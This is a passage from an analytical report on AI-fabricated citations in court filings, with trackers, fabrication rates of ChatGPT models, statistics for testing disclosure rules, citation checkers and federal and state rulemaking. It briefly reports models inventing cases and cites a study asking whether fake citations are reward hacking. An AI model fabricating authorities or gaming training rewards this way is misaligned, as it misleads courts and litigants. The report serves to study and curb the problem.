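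Counts from other countries use different rules. Law360 Canada reported a keyword search that found 211 non-existent cases in 111 Canadian decisions between January 2024 and March 10, 2026. Seven of those decisions were from 2024, 80 from 2025 and 24 from the first ten weeks of 2026. In 29 of the 111, the court never established where the fakes came from, and Charlotin's rules would probably exclude many of those. In Britain, *100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker* (Lee, 2026), kept by a barrister, has reached 100 cases, but it includes suspected cases as well as confirmed ones.

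### Who files them

About 60 percent of the American cases in Charlotin's database in June 2026 involved self-represented litigants, according to UNC Law Library. The share was similar in October 2025, when Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, downloaded the database and found 160 American cases involving self-represented litigants (58 percent) and 114 involving lawyers or paralegals (42 percent). The total grew severalfold between those dates, so the number of cases must have risen in both groups.

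In *Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?*, Pfefferkorn then read the court orders in the 114 lawyer cases and looked up the firms. Of the 129 firms and government offices involved, half were solo practices and 40 percent had 2 to 25 lawyers. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56 percent of cases and the defendant in 31 percent. Only 34 of the orders named the AI tool. Of those, 18 named ChatGPT, but six named Westlaw's AI tools and three named Lexis's. Several of the judges' bans and certificates exempt Westlaw and Lexis.

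Part of the 90 percent reflects who practices law, since Pfefferkorn describes the profession as dominated by small and solo practices. The figure alone therefore doesn't show that small firms are careless. Showing that solo lawyers err more often would require knowing how many briefs they file and how often large firms withdraw bad briefs before a judge writes about them. Pfefferkorn does offer a plausible reason for a real difference, which is that overworked lawyers with little support have the most use for these tools and the least time to check them.

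Her data also show that five lawyers account for 12 of the 114 cases, and that one of them appeared in four within 30 days. These repeat offenders have already ignored a stronger warning than any standing order.

AI use among litigants without lawyers has grown too. *The New Pro Se* (2026) estimates that a net 13.9 percent of recent federal complaints, excluding those on pre-printed forms, show stylistic signs of AI drafting, using a measure calibrated on complaints from before the tools existed. The true share of litigants using AI is probably higher, because the method misses people who used it only for research, translation or light editing.

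### How often the models invent cases

The number of fabricated citations depends on the software as well as on the people using it. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) tested eight models that had each been the default in the free version of ChatGPT, from GPT-3.5 to GPT-5.1. The Princeton researchers gave each model the same 92 requests for legal documents, modeled on filings that had got people into trouble. They looked up the more than 8,000 resulting citations in Westlaw and in CourtListener, a free archive of court opinions. They counted a citation as fabricated if no such case existed or if the reference led to a case with a different name.

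The early GPT-3.5 models fabricated around 25 percent of their citations. The rate fell to 1.23 percent with GPT-4o in mid-2024, then rose to 6.57 percent with GPT-5.1 in late 2025. The researchers estimated that a gap that large would arise by chance about 1 time in 1,000.

Those rates are per citation, and a brief contains many. If the errors are independent, an unchecked brief with 20 citations has a 22 percent chance of containing at least one fake at the lower rate and 74 percent at the higher. At either rate, whether a fake reaches the court depends mostly on whether anyone checks. Newer models also cite more cases per document than early models, and they cite lesser-known cases, which take longer to look up.

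*Are Fake Citations a Form of Reward Hacking?* (November 2026) reports a preregistered experiment on how the later stages of training, and cues in the prompt, affect fabrication in several fields. In law, the fabrication rate was 17.87 percent when the prompt contained no cue. This rate is not comparable with the Princeton figure because the experiment tested checkpoints from different stages of training as well as finished products. It is also too low, because citations that nobody could verify were not counted as fabricated, and legal citations were unverifiable almost a hundred times as often as academic ones. The legal rate rose when the prompt implied that citations were expected, partly because the models then cited more.

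Demir tested a subtler failure. Each question showed a passage from a court opinion with the description of a cited case's holding removed. The model had to pick the right holding from a list or answer that none of them fit. Demir had replaced the correct holding in 1,670 of the 5,314 questions, so "none" was the right answer. Six generative models, mostly small and inexpensive and all using little or no extended reasoning, chose a holding in 38 to 86 percent of those questions. A lawyer who relied on such an answer would cite a real case for a holding it did not contain.

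Courts often see parties cite real authorities that do not support their points, and Charlotin's database included 933 such matters in October. The Fifth Circuit remarked in February 2026 that the problem now often takes the form of false quotations or misstatements of law (Calvert, 2026, *A Ceaseless Struggle*). Invented cases could therefore become less common while errors that are harder to spot become more common.

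Charlotin's view that better models explain the falling totals seems to conflict with the Princeton results. Both could be right, since the Princeton series ends with a model from late 2025 and covers only the free tier. Liu and colleagues also wrote that fabricated citations in filings were "steadily growing", but the graph they based this on shows a cumulative count, which cannot fall.

### Does a rising count show that disclosure fails?

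Walter also argues that one more certificate will not stop a lawyer reckless enough to ignore Rule 11, a claim that does not depend on the counts. The repeat offenders in Pfefferkorn's sample fit this argument, but nobody has measured how many offenders are reckless and how many did not know that ChatGPT invents cases.

The argument from the counts fails for several reasons. First, a national total mixes courts that require disclosure with courts that do not. Few federal judges had an AI order in early 2024, and although coverage has grown since, many of the fabricated citations must have come from courts without a disclosure rule. Suppose, generously, that disclosure rules covered a fifth of all filings and halved fabricated citations there. The national total would then be 10 percent lower than without them. In 2025, however, the number of litigants whom courts caught misusing AI rose sevenfold,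 according to Bloomberg Law's *More AI-Using Litigants Getting Caught Hallucinating* (2025). If the rules had this effect, the rise would have been nearly eightfold without them, but no one could tell from the total whether they did.

The counts also give the number of bad filings but not the total number of filings or the number written with AI. If AI-assisted briefs tripled while fabricated citations doubled, the count would rise even though the average AI-assisted brief had fewer fabricated citations.

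Then there is detection. A tracker sees only the errors that somebody catches and reports:

$$\text{observed errors} = \text{true errors} \times \text{share detected}$$

Both factors can change at the same time, as in this example with assumed figures.

| | Before the rule | After the rule |
|---|---|---|
| True errors per 1,000 filings | 1.0 | 0.8 |
| Share detected | 30% | 60% |
| Observed errors per 1,000 filings | 0.30 | 0.48 |

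Here the rule prevented a fifth of all errors, yet the observed rate rose by 60 percent. It would have fallen only if the detection rate had grown by less than a quarter, to under 37.5 percent.

Detection of fabricated citations very likely improved after 2023. Lawyers have learned that if they expose a fake, the judge may order the other side to pay for their time. In one Illinois case, a law firm and one of its partners had to pay $59,500, Bloomberg Government reported. Judges know what to look for, and some litigants now run automated checkers. A disclosure rule can itself increase detection where it applies, because judges and opponents can see from a heading about AI on the first page which briefs to check.

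Detection can fall as well. Judges may tire of writing opinions about fake cases and simply disregard the citations. Charlotin told Bloomberg that keeping up the database was "starting to feel a bit too much". Reading the 2026 decline as a success for AI rules is therefore open to the same objections as Walter's argument. Applying his method to the totals published five months after his article would lead to the conclusion that the rules were working.

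Single incidents don't show whether the rules have reduced fabricated citations either. In July 2025 a federal judge in Laredo, Texas, Marina Garcia Marmolejo, sanctioned a lawyer whose brief cited only one real case, which the other side had supplied. Her district had issued an order on checking AI output in May, and she had added a similar reminder to her own procedures that month, according to Law360's *Judges' AI Orders Keep Trickling In As Fake Citations Persist*. If the lawyer wrote the brief after May, the incident shows that a reminder does not stop everyone, but even a rule that stopped half of all offenders would leave many cases like this one.

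### How many filings a fair test would need

Fabricated citations are probably rare among all court filings, and rare events take a lot of data to study. Suppose that without a rule 1 filing in 1,000 contains a fabricated citation, and that a rule would cut this to 0.5 in 1,000. Researchers usually want 80 percent power at the 5 percent level. That means a study would detect a real halving four times out of five, and would wrongly report an effect one time in twenty if the rule did nothing. The number of filings needed in each group is

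$$n = \frac{(z_{\alpha/2} + z_{\beta})^2 \,[\,p_1(1-p_1) + p_2(1-p_2)\,]}{(p_1 - p_2)^2}$$

where $p_1 = 0.001$ and $p_2 = 0.0005$ are the two error rates, and $z_{\alpha/2} = 1.96$ and $z_{\beta} = 0.84$ are the standard values for that level and that power. The result is about 47,000 filings with the rule and 47,000 without it.

The study would have to observe about 47 errors in one group and 24 in the other. To detect a halving of any rare error, the number of filings needed per group is roughly 47 divided by the starting rate. If researchers could see only half of the errors, the observed starting rate would drop to 0.5 per 1,000 and they would need about 94,000 filings per group. If they studied only briefs by self-represented litigants, and 5 in 1,000 of those contained a fake citation, they would need about 9,400 per group.

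The formula treats each filing as an independent piece of evidence, which it is not. Filings before the same judge come from the same local bar and the same mix of cases, and one lawyer may file several bad briefs. Statisticians allow for this by multiplying the sample by a design effect,

$$D = 1 + (m - 1)\rho$$

where $m$ is the number of filings per judge and $\rho$ measures how alike one judge's filings are, from 0 for not at all to 1 for identical. With 500 filings per judge and a correlation of 0.01, the design effect is 5.99 and each group needs about 280,000 filings. These would have to come from some 560 judges per group, or more than 1,100 in all, and Barker counted only 603 active district judges. Reading more filings per judge would not help much. With this correlation, a study needs at least 470 judges per group however many briefs each of them receives.

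Whether a study is feasible depends on the correlation between filings before the same judge, which nobody knows. A correlation of 0.01 is probably too pessimistic for such a rare error. It implies that the error rate in filings before a given judge typically differs from the average by about 3 per 1,000, which is three times the average itself. If the typical difference were 1 per 1,000, the correlation would be 0.001. Each group would then need about 70,000 filings from 140 judges, which the federal courts could supply. Anyone planning a study should estimate the correlation from old filings before choosing a design.

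### The cost of each error prevented

Even a rule that works may not be worth its compliance burden. The natural measure is the number of hours that filers spend on the rule for each error it prevents:

$$\text{cost per error prevented} = \frac{h}{r_0 - r_1}$$

Here $h$ is the extra time the rule adds to an average filing, and $r_0$ and $r_1$ are the true error rates without the rule and with it. Suppose that finding and following an AI rule takes half an hour per case and each case has ten filings, so $h$ is 0.05 hours. If the rule cuts errors from 1 to 0.5 per 1,000 filings, it takes 100 hours of extra work to prevent one error. If it cuts them only to 0.9, it takes 500 hours. If the rule doesn't reduce errors, no amount of time spent following it will prevent one.

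Whether 100 hours is too much depends on how much a fabricated citation costs everyone else. At an assumed $300 an hour, 100 hours comes to $30,000. The $59,500 award in Illinois suggests that a bad case can cost the opponent more than that, but a New York magistrate judge wrote in April 2025 that sanctions tended to run from $1,500 to $5,000. Fines are also a poor guide to the loss because judges set them to punish, not to measure it. An opponent may find a fake in ten minutes, but one that gets into a judge's ruling does far more harm. The chair of the Senate Judiciary Committee has publicly criticized two federal judges over faulty rulings of this kind.

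Nobody has the data to apply the formula yet. No one has timed filers, and the true error rate with or without a rule is unknown because the trackers record only the errors that courts detect and report. The numerator should also include the time lawyers lose by avoiding useful tools, but not the time they spend on checks Rule 11 already requires.

### Checking citations by machine

Software could supply the missing error rates. A citation to an American case gives the volume, the series of reports and the page, so a program can look up the reference and check whether the case there has the name cited. In an example from Liu and colleagues, "995 F.2d 348" leads to a real case, but not the one the citation names. The Free Law Project, a nonprofit that runs CourtListener, has offered a free tool for this since 2024. Hicks (2026) explains in *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records*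 that the tool matches citations against more than 18 million in the archive and flags those it can't find.

Other fields have already done this on a large scale. *LLM hallucinations in the wild* (Yin, 2026) audits 111 million references in 2.5 million scientific papers and conservatively estimates that 146,932 references were fabricated in 2025 alone. Preprint moderators and journals had caught only a fraction of them. The audit checked every reference, not just those that had caused trouble, so its data can be used to calculate a fabrication rate, while the court trackers' data cannot.

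Legal citations are harder to check in one respect, because no free archive contains every opinion. Hicks points out that most American cases are in state courts, and public collections cover those courts much less completely than federal ones. A case that cannot be found may be unpublished, available only from a paid service, or miscited because of a typing error. In one brief written before AI tools spread, the Princeton team's checker found a citation to volume 216 where the writer had meant 276.

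When few briefs contain fabricated citations, such false alarms far outnumber the real finds. Suppose a tool wrongly flags 1 percent of genuine citations and a typical brief has 20 of them. About 18 percent of briefs with no fakes will trigger at least one alarm. Among 1,000 briefs, one of which contains a fake, the tool would flag about 180 of the others as well as the bad one. If it wrongly flagged only one genuine citation in 1,000, it would still flag about 20 briefs with no fakes. Someone has to recheck each flagged citation, preferably in Westlaw or Lexis, before calling it fabricated.

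AI agents that search legal databases can take over part of that second look. The Princeton researchers put errors into excerpts from federal appellate briefs filed between 2012 and 2021, added a set of AI-written descriptions of cases, and asked five models to find the errors. The best agent, based on GPT-5, found 84.4 percent of them, but its combined score for accuracy and completeness was only 55 percent, which implies that about six in ten of its alarms were false. It caught 95.2 percent of quotations with a changed word, 83.2 percent of misdescribed holdings and 52.8 percent of wrong page references. *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?*, by Liu and colleagues, reports that an earlier version caught every non-existent case, and attributes the trouble with page numbers to free databases that omit the official pagination.

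Cost is no longer much of an obstacle. In Demir's test, one specialized model, which returns a probability for each answer instead of writing text, was as accurate as the best generative model and cost about a cent per 1,000 questions. When Demir accepted the generative model's answer only if a specialized model agreed, and sent the questions where they disagreed to a person, the number of wrong citations fell by half.

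Two proposals would build such checks into the filing process. Walter wants every lawyer to attach a copy of each cited case, and wants the courts' electronic filing system to reject a brief if a citation has no matching copy. He reasons that an invented case has no text to attach, but the lawyers in *Mata* filed ChatGPT's texts of the fake opinions when the judge asked for copies. The system would therefore have to compare the copies with an independent archive, and then the lawyer would hardly need to attach them. Liu and colleagues suggest that court software screen filings at or before submission and flag problems for the clerks. That would put less work on self-represented litigants, who often have no access to paid databases. The clerk could also discard a false alarm, whereas an automatic rejection could make an honest filer miss a deadline.

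### A study the courts could run

Some of the work could start without anyone's permission. Federal filings are public records, and the Free Law Project also runs a free archive that holds many of them. The Ropes & Gray list sorts AI orders by judge and court, which would help a researcher find the rules and their dates. The researcher could run the same citation check on briefs from before and after each order, and on briefs from judges who never issued one. Because the software would check every brief the same way, differences in judges' vigilance would no longer distort the comparison. But judges chose when to act, often soon after an embarrassing incident, so some of the improvement might have happened anyway.

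Drawing lots for the start dates would remove that problem. Suppose 48 districts agree to adopt the same verification rule, and twelve are assigned by lot to each of four start dates, six months apart. Each district would serve as a comparison until it adopted the rule, and every district would eventually have it. With about six active judges in an average district, 48 districts would include roughly 300 judges, about enough if the correlation within a judge's filings is 0.001. Fewer districts would be needed if they were large.

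The analysis would estimate

$$\log(\text{error rate}_{jt}) = a_j + c_t + b\,R_{jt}$$

for judge $j$ in month $t$. The term $a_j$ is the judge's usual level, and $c_t$ captures anything that affects all courts in a given month, such as a new version of ChatGPT. $R_{jt}$ is 1 if the rule is in force and 0 if not. The rule multiplies the error rate by $e^b$, so a value of 0.5 would mean that it halved the errors. Tracking each judge over time takes out stable differences between judges, which the simple two-group calculation has to treat as noise, though allowing for the calendar uses up some of the data again.

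The districts would have to pool their data in one format, because no single district has enough briefs to learn much from its own. For every brief, they would record the judge, the date, the type of document, whether the filer had a lawyer, the number of citations and the number that failed the check. People who don't know which courts have the rule would verify the flagged citations by hand, along with a random sample of unflagged ones to estimate what the software misses. Running the software on briefs from before 2022 would show how many flags ordinary human error produces. A few hundred volunteer lawyers and self-represented litigants could log the minutes they spend on the rule, which would supply $h$ for the cost formula.

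The study would still understate the rule's effect, because lawyers who practice in several districts and learn to check citations in one with the rule would also check them in those without it. Judges in the study would also have to suspend their own AI orders, which some may refuse to do.

The hardest question is what to do with the flags. A court that knows a brief cites an invented case can hardly ignore it. The researchers could check briefs only after the judge has decided the motion, which would keep the checks from distorting the results but let some fake citations do harm first. Or they could pass every flag to the judge from the start, in districts with and without the rule. Filers would then soon learn that their citations are checked by machine, and the study would show only what a certificate adds when the court already checks citations itself.

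## Attempts at one federal rule on AI

Since 2023, one federal appeals court and two national rules committees have worked on uniform rules about AI, but none has adopted one. The Fifth Circuit dropped a proposed certificate for AI-assisted briefs in 2024. In April 2026 the civil rules committee stopped considering a rule on invented citations, and in May the evidence committee postponed a rule on AI output offered as evidence. A magistrate judge in Florida then asked the civil committee to reconsider.

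### The Fifth Circuit's certificate

In November 2023 the Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, proposed adding a statement about generative AI to the certificate in which filers already attest to a brief's length and typeface. Anyone filing a document, with or without a lawyer, would have had to certify either that they had not used generative AI to draft it or that a human had checked all the generated text for accuracy, including the citations and legal analysis, and approved it. Under the proposal, the court could strike the document and sanction the signer for a material misrepresentation.

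Judge Starr had been asking lawyers in Dallas for much the same promise for six months. The proposal covered only papers filed in the appeals court, so it would not have replaced Starr's order or any other judge's. Lawyers would have had one rule for appeals from nine districts, in addition to whatever those districts required.

Most lawyers who commented objected. Many thought the existing rules were enough, and some, like Carolyn Elefant, could not tell what would count as using AI. SoCal Appellate's *5th drops proposed AI rule* (2024) reports that on June 10, 2024 the court announced it would not adopt the rule, which would have been the first of its kind at the appellate level. The court reminded filers that they already had to check their briefs for accuracy, and warned that using AI would not excuse an otherwise sanctionable filing.

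The court had little except argument to go on, because nobody had measured the effects of the existing rules. Starr's order was a year old, and the Eastern District of Texas had had a rule for self-represented litigants since December. The decision did not reduce the number of rules Texas lawyers had to follow. Twelve weeks later the Northern District's disclosure rule took effect, so a Dallas lawyer who uses ChatGPT must now say so on the first page of a brief in the trial court but not on appeal.

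### Rule 707 and evidence from machines

Proposed Rule 707 of the Federal Rules of Evidence, which articles on AI in court often mention alongside the standing orders, would govern what a judge or jury may consider as evidence at trial. It would not cover how lawyers draft their filings, so a lawyer who cited an invented case in a motion would not break it.

The committee was worried about a gap in the rules on experts. Suppose the police run a blurry surveillance photo through a face-matching program, which picks out the defendant. If a human examiner had made the match, Rule 702 would require the prosecution to show that the testimony would help the jury and rested on sufficient facts and reliable methods, reliably applied. But the prosecution might instead call the employee who ran the program and knows nothing about how it works. Jesse Furman, the federal judge in Manhattan who chairs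 the committee, explained in *Report of the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules* (2026) that Rule 702 does not clearly apply in that situation. The defense also cannot cross-examine a program.

The two-sentence draft published in August 2025 covered machine-generated evidence that a party offered without an expert and that would have fallen under Rule 702 if a witness had testified to it. A court could admit such evidence only if it met Rule 702's requirements. The draft exempted "simple scientific instruments".

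The committee held two hearings in January 2026 and received 59 written comments by February 16. Three supported the rule as it stood, 27 supported it with changes and 27 opposed it. A proposal on the use of old convictions to discredit witnesses, published at the same time, drew 15 comments, all but one strongly in favor.

Many critics thought "machine-generated" was far too broad because it could include faxes and emails. The exemption for simple instruments didn't help. The committee's draft note gave a mercury thermometer as an example, and the American Association for Justice (AAJ, 2026), which represents plaintiffs' lawyers, replied that a thermometer reading isn't machine-generated in the first place. Daniel Capra, the law professor who drafts for the committee, had argued that judges would have the good sense to apply the rule only to machine output that imitates human thinking, but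 the association was less confident. In response to the criticism, the committee replaced "machine-generated" with "artificial intelligence" and deleted the exemption.

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a free-market legal group, applauded the rule's goal but raised a more awkward objection, predicting that the text would encourage parties to offer unreliable evidence. A rule that sets conditions for offering AI output without an expert can look like permission not to use one. Capra answered with three redrafts. One required an expert to persuade the judge that the output was reliable. Another required the expert to appear before the jury as well, which would have made the new rule nearly identical to Rule 702. The members preferred a more flexible version, under which the party must ordinarily provide an expert but a judge may accept other proof, such as validation studies showing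 a low error rate, "in exceptional circumstances".

Under that version, the jury might still see the output with nobody to cross-examine, because an expert could satisfy the judge before trial, perhaps only by affidavit. The draft note acknowledges this concern and suggests telling jurors that machines make mistakes.

Other critics wanted a separate standard for machines. In testimony that the Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) collected for the first hearing, one witness said that judges should not have to translate terms meant for human expertise to fit models and algorithms, and that a better standard was worth the extra time. Capra replied that experts often rely on AI, so a separate standard would subject the same testimony to two tests.

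The remaining dispute is over whether the rule is needed. The American Bar Association called it redundant, according to LexVisio's *Federal Rules Committee Still Reviewing AI Expert Witnesses* (2026). Elizabeth Shapiro of the Department of Justice told the committee the department would rather have no Rule 707, because trial judges can already demand an expert and parties had yet to offer AI evidence without one. Nicole Owens, a federal public defender in Idaho, said defenders were already seeing such evidence. She distinguished a program that copies the contents of a phone from one that searches them for patterns and relationships, as an expert normally would. Andrea Roth, a law professor at Berkeley, added that under the present rules a judge could admit the results of such a search through an ordinary witness, with no check on their reliability.

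Shapiro and Owens disagree about a fact, and each speaks for an interested party, since prosecutors offer much of this evidence and defenders have to answer it. A search of trial records for AI output admitted without an expert would do much to settle the disagreement. The comments could not settle it, but they did expose the drafting problems.

The revised draft has its own problems. It uses a 2020 statute's definition of AI as a machine-based system that can make predictions, recommendations or decisions for objectives people have set. This might include a spreadsheet that forecasts sales. The draft also exempts facts that a court can accept without proof, such as a distance on Google Maps, but the note describes an exemption for any AI process whose reliability a court can accept without proof. These differ because a court may accept that a mapping service gets distances right without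 accepting its estimate of when a particular driver arrived.

On May 7, 2026, the committee decided unanimously to take the revised draft to a conference of technical experts and trial lawyers at its fall meeting. That meeting is set for October 15 in Boston, according to PolicyRisk's *Judicial Conference Rules Committee Schedules January Meeting*. Lawyers for Civil Justice, a coalition of corporations and defense lawyers, describes the conference's purpose in *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee* as deciding whether the rule is necessary and, if so, how to write one that courts and companies can use. The members had already agreed that the revised draft would need another round of public comment before it could become a rule.

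### A deepfake rule held in reserve

The conference also had a second draft to consider, Rule 901(c), on deepfakes, meaning recordings, images or documents that a party has fabricated with generative AI. At present a party can show the jury a video if there is enough evidence for a reasonable juror to find it genuine, and a witness who says "I recognize those people" may be enough. Under the draft, the opponent would first have to produce evidence that the item is fake. The party offering it would then have to convince the judge that it is more likely than not genuine.

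Shapiro pointed out that if nobody can detect a good deepfake, the opponent cannot make the first showing. Capra admitted the difficulty but thought there would often be other clues, such as the device the file came from. Some members saw no need for the rule, since courts have always dealt with forgeries and offering a fake is already a crime. Others thought it would be a mistake to wait.

For this draft, the committee had data from a Federal Judicial Center survey of every federal trial judge. The survey drew 931 replies, a response rate of 45 percent. Only 15 of the judges who replied, or 1.6 percent, had encountered a deepfake challenge, which was a main reason the committee waited.

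Like the counts of fabricated citations, the survey misses undetected cases, because a deepfake that nobody suspects is never challenged. One judge described a defendant who had pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice for fabricating a recording that got someone else indicted. The question of a deepfake came up only at sentencing.

The committee plans to perfect the draft and hold it in reserve, so that it is "ready to go without delay" if the problem grows. This would save drafting time, but the remaining steps take more than two years.

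### How long a federal rule takes

Each proposal passes through the same bodies, most of which meet once or twice a year for this purpose. Proposals are normally published in August. The Supreme Court must send a rule to Congress by May 1, and the rule can take effect no earlier than December 1 of that year. A committee that puts a draft aside for one meeting can easily delay it by a full year.

In the table, Rule 609 is the proposal on old convictions that went out for comment alongside Rule 707. The criminal rule is a correction with little opposition so far. All dates after autumn 2026 assume no setbacks.

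| Step | Evidence Rule 609 | Criminal Rule 11 | Rule 707, if republished at the first chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Advisory committee approves a draft | May 2025 | April 2026 | Spring 2027 |
| Standing committee approves publication | June 2025 | June 2026 | June 2027 |
| Public comment | August 2025 to February 2026 | August 2026 to February 2027 | August 2027 to February 2028 |
| Advisory committee's final vote | May 2026 | Spring 2027 | Spring 2028 |
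| Standing committee's final vote | June 2026 | June 2027 | June 2028 |
| Judicial Conference | September 2026 | September 2027 | September 2028 |
| Supreme Court sends the rule to Congress | By May 1, 2027 | By May 1, 2028 | By May 1, 2029 |
| Earliest effective date | December 1, 2027 | December 1, 2028 | December 1, 2029 |

The criminal rule covers guilty pleas and is unrelated to AI or to the civil Rule 11. It requires judges to tell defendants about possible "departures" from the sentencing guidelines, which the U.S. Sentencing Commission removed from the process in 2025. Patricia Barksdale, a magistrate judge in Jacksonville, Florida, suggested updating the rule, and the committee first discussed it in November 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Hon. Patricia Barksdale (25-CR-N)*. The change will therefore take at least three years.

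Urgency does little to speed up federal rulemaking. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit held that a court could not force a distant witness to testify at trial by video. The civil rules committee saw "considerable urgency" in undoing that decision, but its amendment can take effect in December 2027 at the earliest, more than four years after the ruling.

The evidence committee began its work on AI in 2023, and the project will have taken six years if Rule 707 keeps to the schedule in the table. The free version of ChatGPT went through eight default models in about half that time, and the share of their citations that were made up fell sharply and then rose again. A rule that described the software of 2023 would have been out of date before the comment period closed. The deepfake draft is already dated because it takes its definition of generative AI from an October 2023 presidential order that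 President Trump revoked in January 2025.

Judge James Dever, who chairs the standing committee, told the evidence committee that deliberation is "a feature and not a bug" of the process. It can catch mistakes that nobody is there to catch when a judge writes a standing order. For example, the Judicial Conference approved new disclosure requirements for outside groups that file briefs in appeals, and sent them to the Supreme Court. Its executive committee then noticed that one provision might expose the names of the groups' new members and discourage them from giving money. The rulemakers withdrew the whole package in March 2026 and removed the provision, as the standing committee recounted in its *Summary of the Report of the Judicial Conference Committee on Rules* (2026).

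Slow rulemaking does less harm when a rule does not describe the technology. Rule 11's duty of reasonable inquiry, for example, took its present form in 1993, and Castel could apply it to ChatGPT thirty years later without amendment.

### Proposals to amend Rule 11

On April 14, 2026, the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules voted unanimously to drop a proposal on AI "hallucinations" (Vance, 2026, *Report of the Advisory Committee on Civil Rules*). The committee, chaired by Judge Sarah Vance of New Orleans, dropped four other subjects at the same meeting, including mandatory help for self-represented litigants.

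The committee met that day in the Charlotte courthouse of the Western District of North Carolina, which partially bans AI. Judge Lauck, who had put AI clauses into her own case orders in Virginia, attended as a member, as did Zachary Clopton, who had written with Levy that AI was a good subject for courts to share information about. The members therefore had some first-hand knowledge of local practice, but no court had measured its effects.

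Six weeks later Barksdale (2026) sent the committee her own proposal, *Rules Suggestion*. She asked it to add a fifth item to the list of things that people certify when they present a paper to a federal court: "the legal authorities exist and are accurately cited". She modeled the item on an amendment the Florida Supreme Court had made to that state's rules. Among other things, she wanted to prevent more standing orders from judges who think Rule 11 leaves a gap, and she pointed to one of two such orders in her own district.

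Rule 11 leaves a narrow gap. Suppose a lawyer correctly states that the deadline for a certain claim is two years but cites an invented case for it. The rule currently requires legal contentions to rest on existing law, and this one does, so the lawyer could argue that the filing did not violate the rule. Castel rejected a similar excuse, but the invented cases before him supported a doubtful argument. Under Barksdale's text, citing the invented case would itself be a violation.

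Her wording is less clear about real cases that lawyers misdescribe, which are a growing share of the problem. A brief can give the correct name, volume and page of a decision but misstate the holding. Some judges would probably say the lawyer had not "accurately cited" the case, while others would say the citation was fine and the argument wrong. A one-sentence committee note could settle this.

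The amendment would also leave the rest of Rule 11 unchanged, including the 21-day grace period, so a careless lawyer who cited a fake case and withdrew it after being caught could still escape a Rule 11 penalty. The new item would have the same opening words as the others, so a lawyer would certify only what a reasonable inquiry had shown.

The change would add almost no work for filers. They already sign their papers, and the signature would certify one more thing. They would not have to attach a form or search a judge's web page, and because the text does not mention AI, they would not have to work out whether Grammarly counts. Measured by hours spent per error prevented, such a rule is worth having even if it prevents very few errors. It may well prevent very few, because lawyers who sign without thinking about four certifications will probably not think about a fifth.

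Barksdale's larger hope, that a national rule would stop judges from writing their own, seems only partly realistic. Rule 83 forbids local rules that duplicate a national one, so a district could no longer adopt a local rule that merely told filers to check that their authorities exist. But a judge's standing order only has to be consistent with the national rules, and an order that repeats one is consistent with it. Orders that ban AI, demand disclosure or require lawyers to keep their prompts deal with matters her text leaves open. When the committee wanted to end local variation in disclosure of witnesses and documents in 2000, it expressly stated in its note that standing orders could not change the national duty, but Barksdale's suggestion includes no such statement.

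The committee's current proposal to let people without lawyers use the courts' electronic filing systems could be a better model for a national AI rule. Under that proposal, districts could set reasonable conditions, but they could not exclude everyone without a lawyer unless they allowed reasonable exceptions or offered another electronic way to file. An AI rule could similarly set a common duty to verify citations, allow some local additions, and limit outright bans.

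Barksdale's letter was the 21st civil-rule suggestion of 2026 on the list kept by U.S. Courts, which had reached 49 by November. The committee scheduled its next meeting for October 21. Even if the members changed their minds at once, the amendment could not take effect before December 2029.

### Guidance for the judges themselves

The judiciary has moved faster on its own use of AI. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts set up an AI task force early in 2025 and sent interim guidance to the courts on July 31. The office's director, Robert Conrad, described the guidance that October in a letter to Senator Charles Grassley, who had asked about the two judges' faulty rulings. The guidance allows judges and their staff to use and test AI tools but cautions them against delegating core judicial work, such as deciding cases. It also recommends that they check everything AI produces and consider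 whether to disclose that they used it.

This is close to what many standing orders require of lawyers, except that judges don't have to sign a certificate or face sanctions under the guidance. The task force also encouraged courts to write their own local policies, so the rules for judges may vary as much as those for lawyers.

### Local rules as evidence

The committees have made little use of the local AI rules as evidence, understandably so for Rule 707, since orders about briefs provide no evidence about face-matching software. The evidence committee relied on two symposia, the public comments, a search of court decisions and the Center's survey. At the May meeting, Furman thought that publishing the deepfake draft might at least bring in useful data. One member objected that the public expects a published draft to be one the committee is ready to adopt, and the conference was the compromise.

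For the civil rules, by contrast, more than three years of local orders bear directly on whether Rule 11 needs a new certification. Barksdale cited one as a sign that some judges see a gap but offered no evidence of how it had worked. The Center does not seem to have studied any of them for the committee.

The committee is doing this with another subject, the outside funding of lawsuits. Since June 2021 the District of New Jersey has required parties to name any outsider who is paying for their lawsuit in return for a stake in the result. The committee has had a proposal for a national rule on such funding since 2014, and it asked the Center to study New Jersey's experience. Vance's report lists the committee's questions: how often parties disclose a funder, in what kinds of case, and whether a disclosure has ever led the judge to do anything. So far the Center has found no major problems.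 The main nuisance was that lawyers without funders filed statements saying so, until the court told them this was unnecessary.

New Jersey's rule is easy to study because the whole district follows one text with a known starting date, and each disclosure puts a document in the case file. The Northern District of Texas has had an AI rule with the same features since September 2024, so the Center could study it similarly, starting with who discloses AI use and how the judges respond.

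## State courts: one statewide rule or local orders

State courts hear most American lawsuits, and their rulemakers can move much faster than the federal committees. The Florida Supreme Court announced a rule on cited authorities on May 28, 2026, and it took effect 18 days later. The similar amendment that Barksdale proposed for the federal Rule 11 could not take effect before December 2029. Florida and New York each adopted one text for the whole state in 2026, partly to keep judges from writing conflicting rules. North Carolina has left the matter to its local courts.

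### New York's policy and optional rule

Part 161 of the New York state courts' administrative rules, in effect since June 1, 2026 for civil and criminal cases, combines a statewide policy with a model rule that judges may adopt or ignore. Under the policy, courts should not prohibit lawyers and parties from using AI to prepare papers or require them to disclose its use on filing, because their duties "already apply to all submissions" (New York State Unified Court System, *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts*, 2026).

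The model rule requires anyone who uses AI on a paper to review it carefully and "independently ensure" that it contains no invented cases, statutes or other material. Signing the paper certifies that the signer did so, and a judge may impose sanctions or "other remedial action" if the signer did not. The rule covers lawyers and self-represented litigants, but only before judges who adopt it. Before other judges, an older rule still applies, under which anyone who signs a paper certifies that it contains no false statements of material fact and no frivolous legal arguments.

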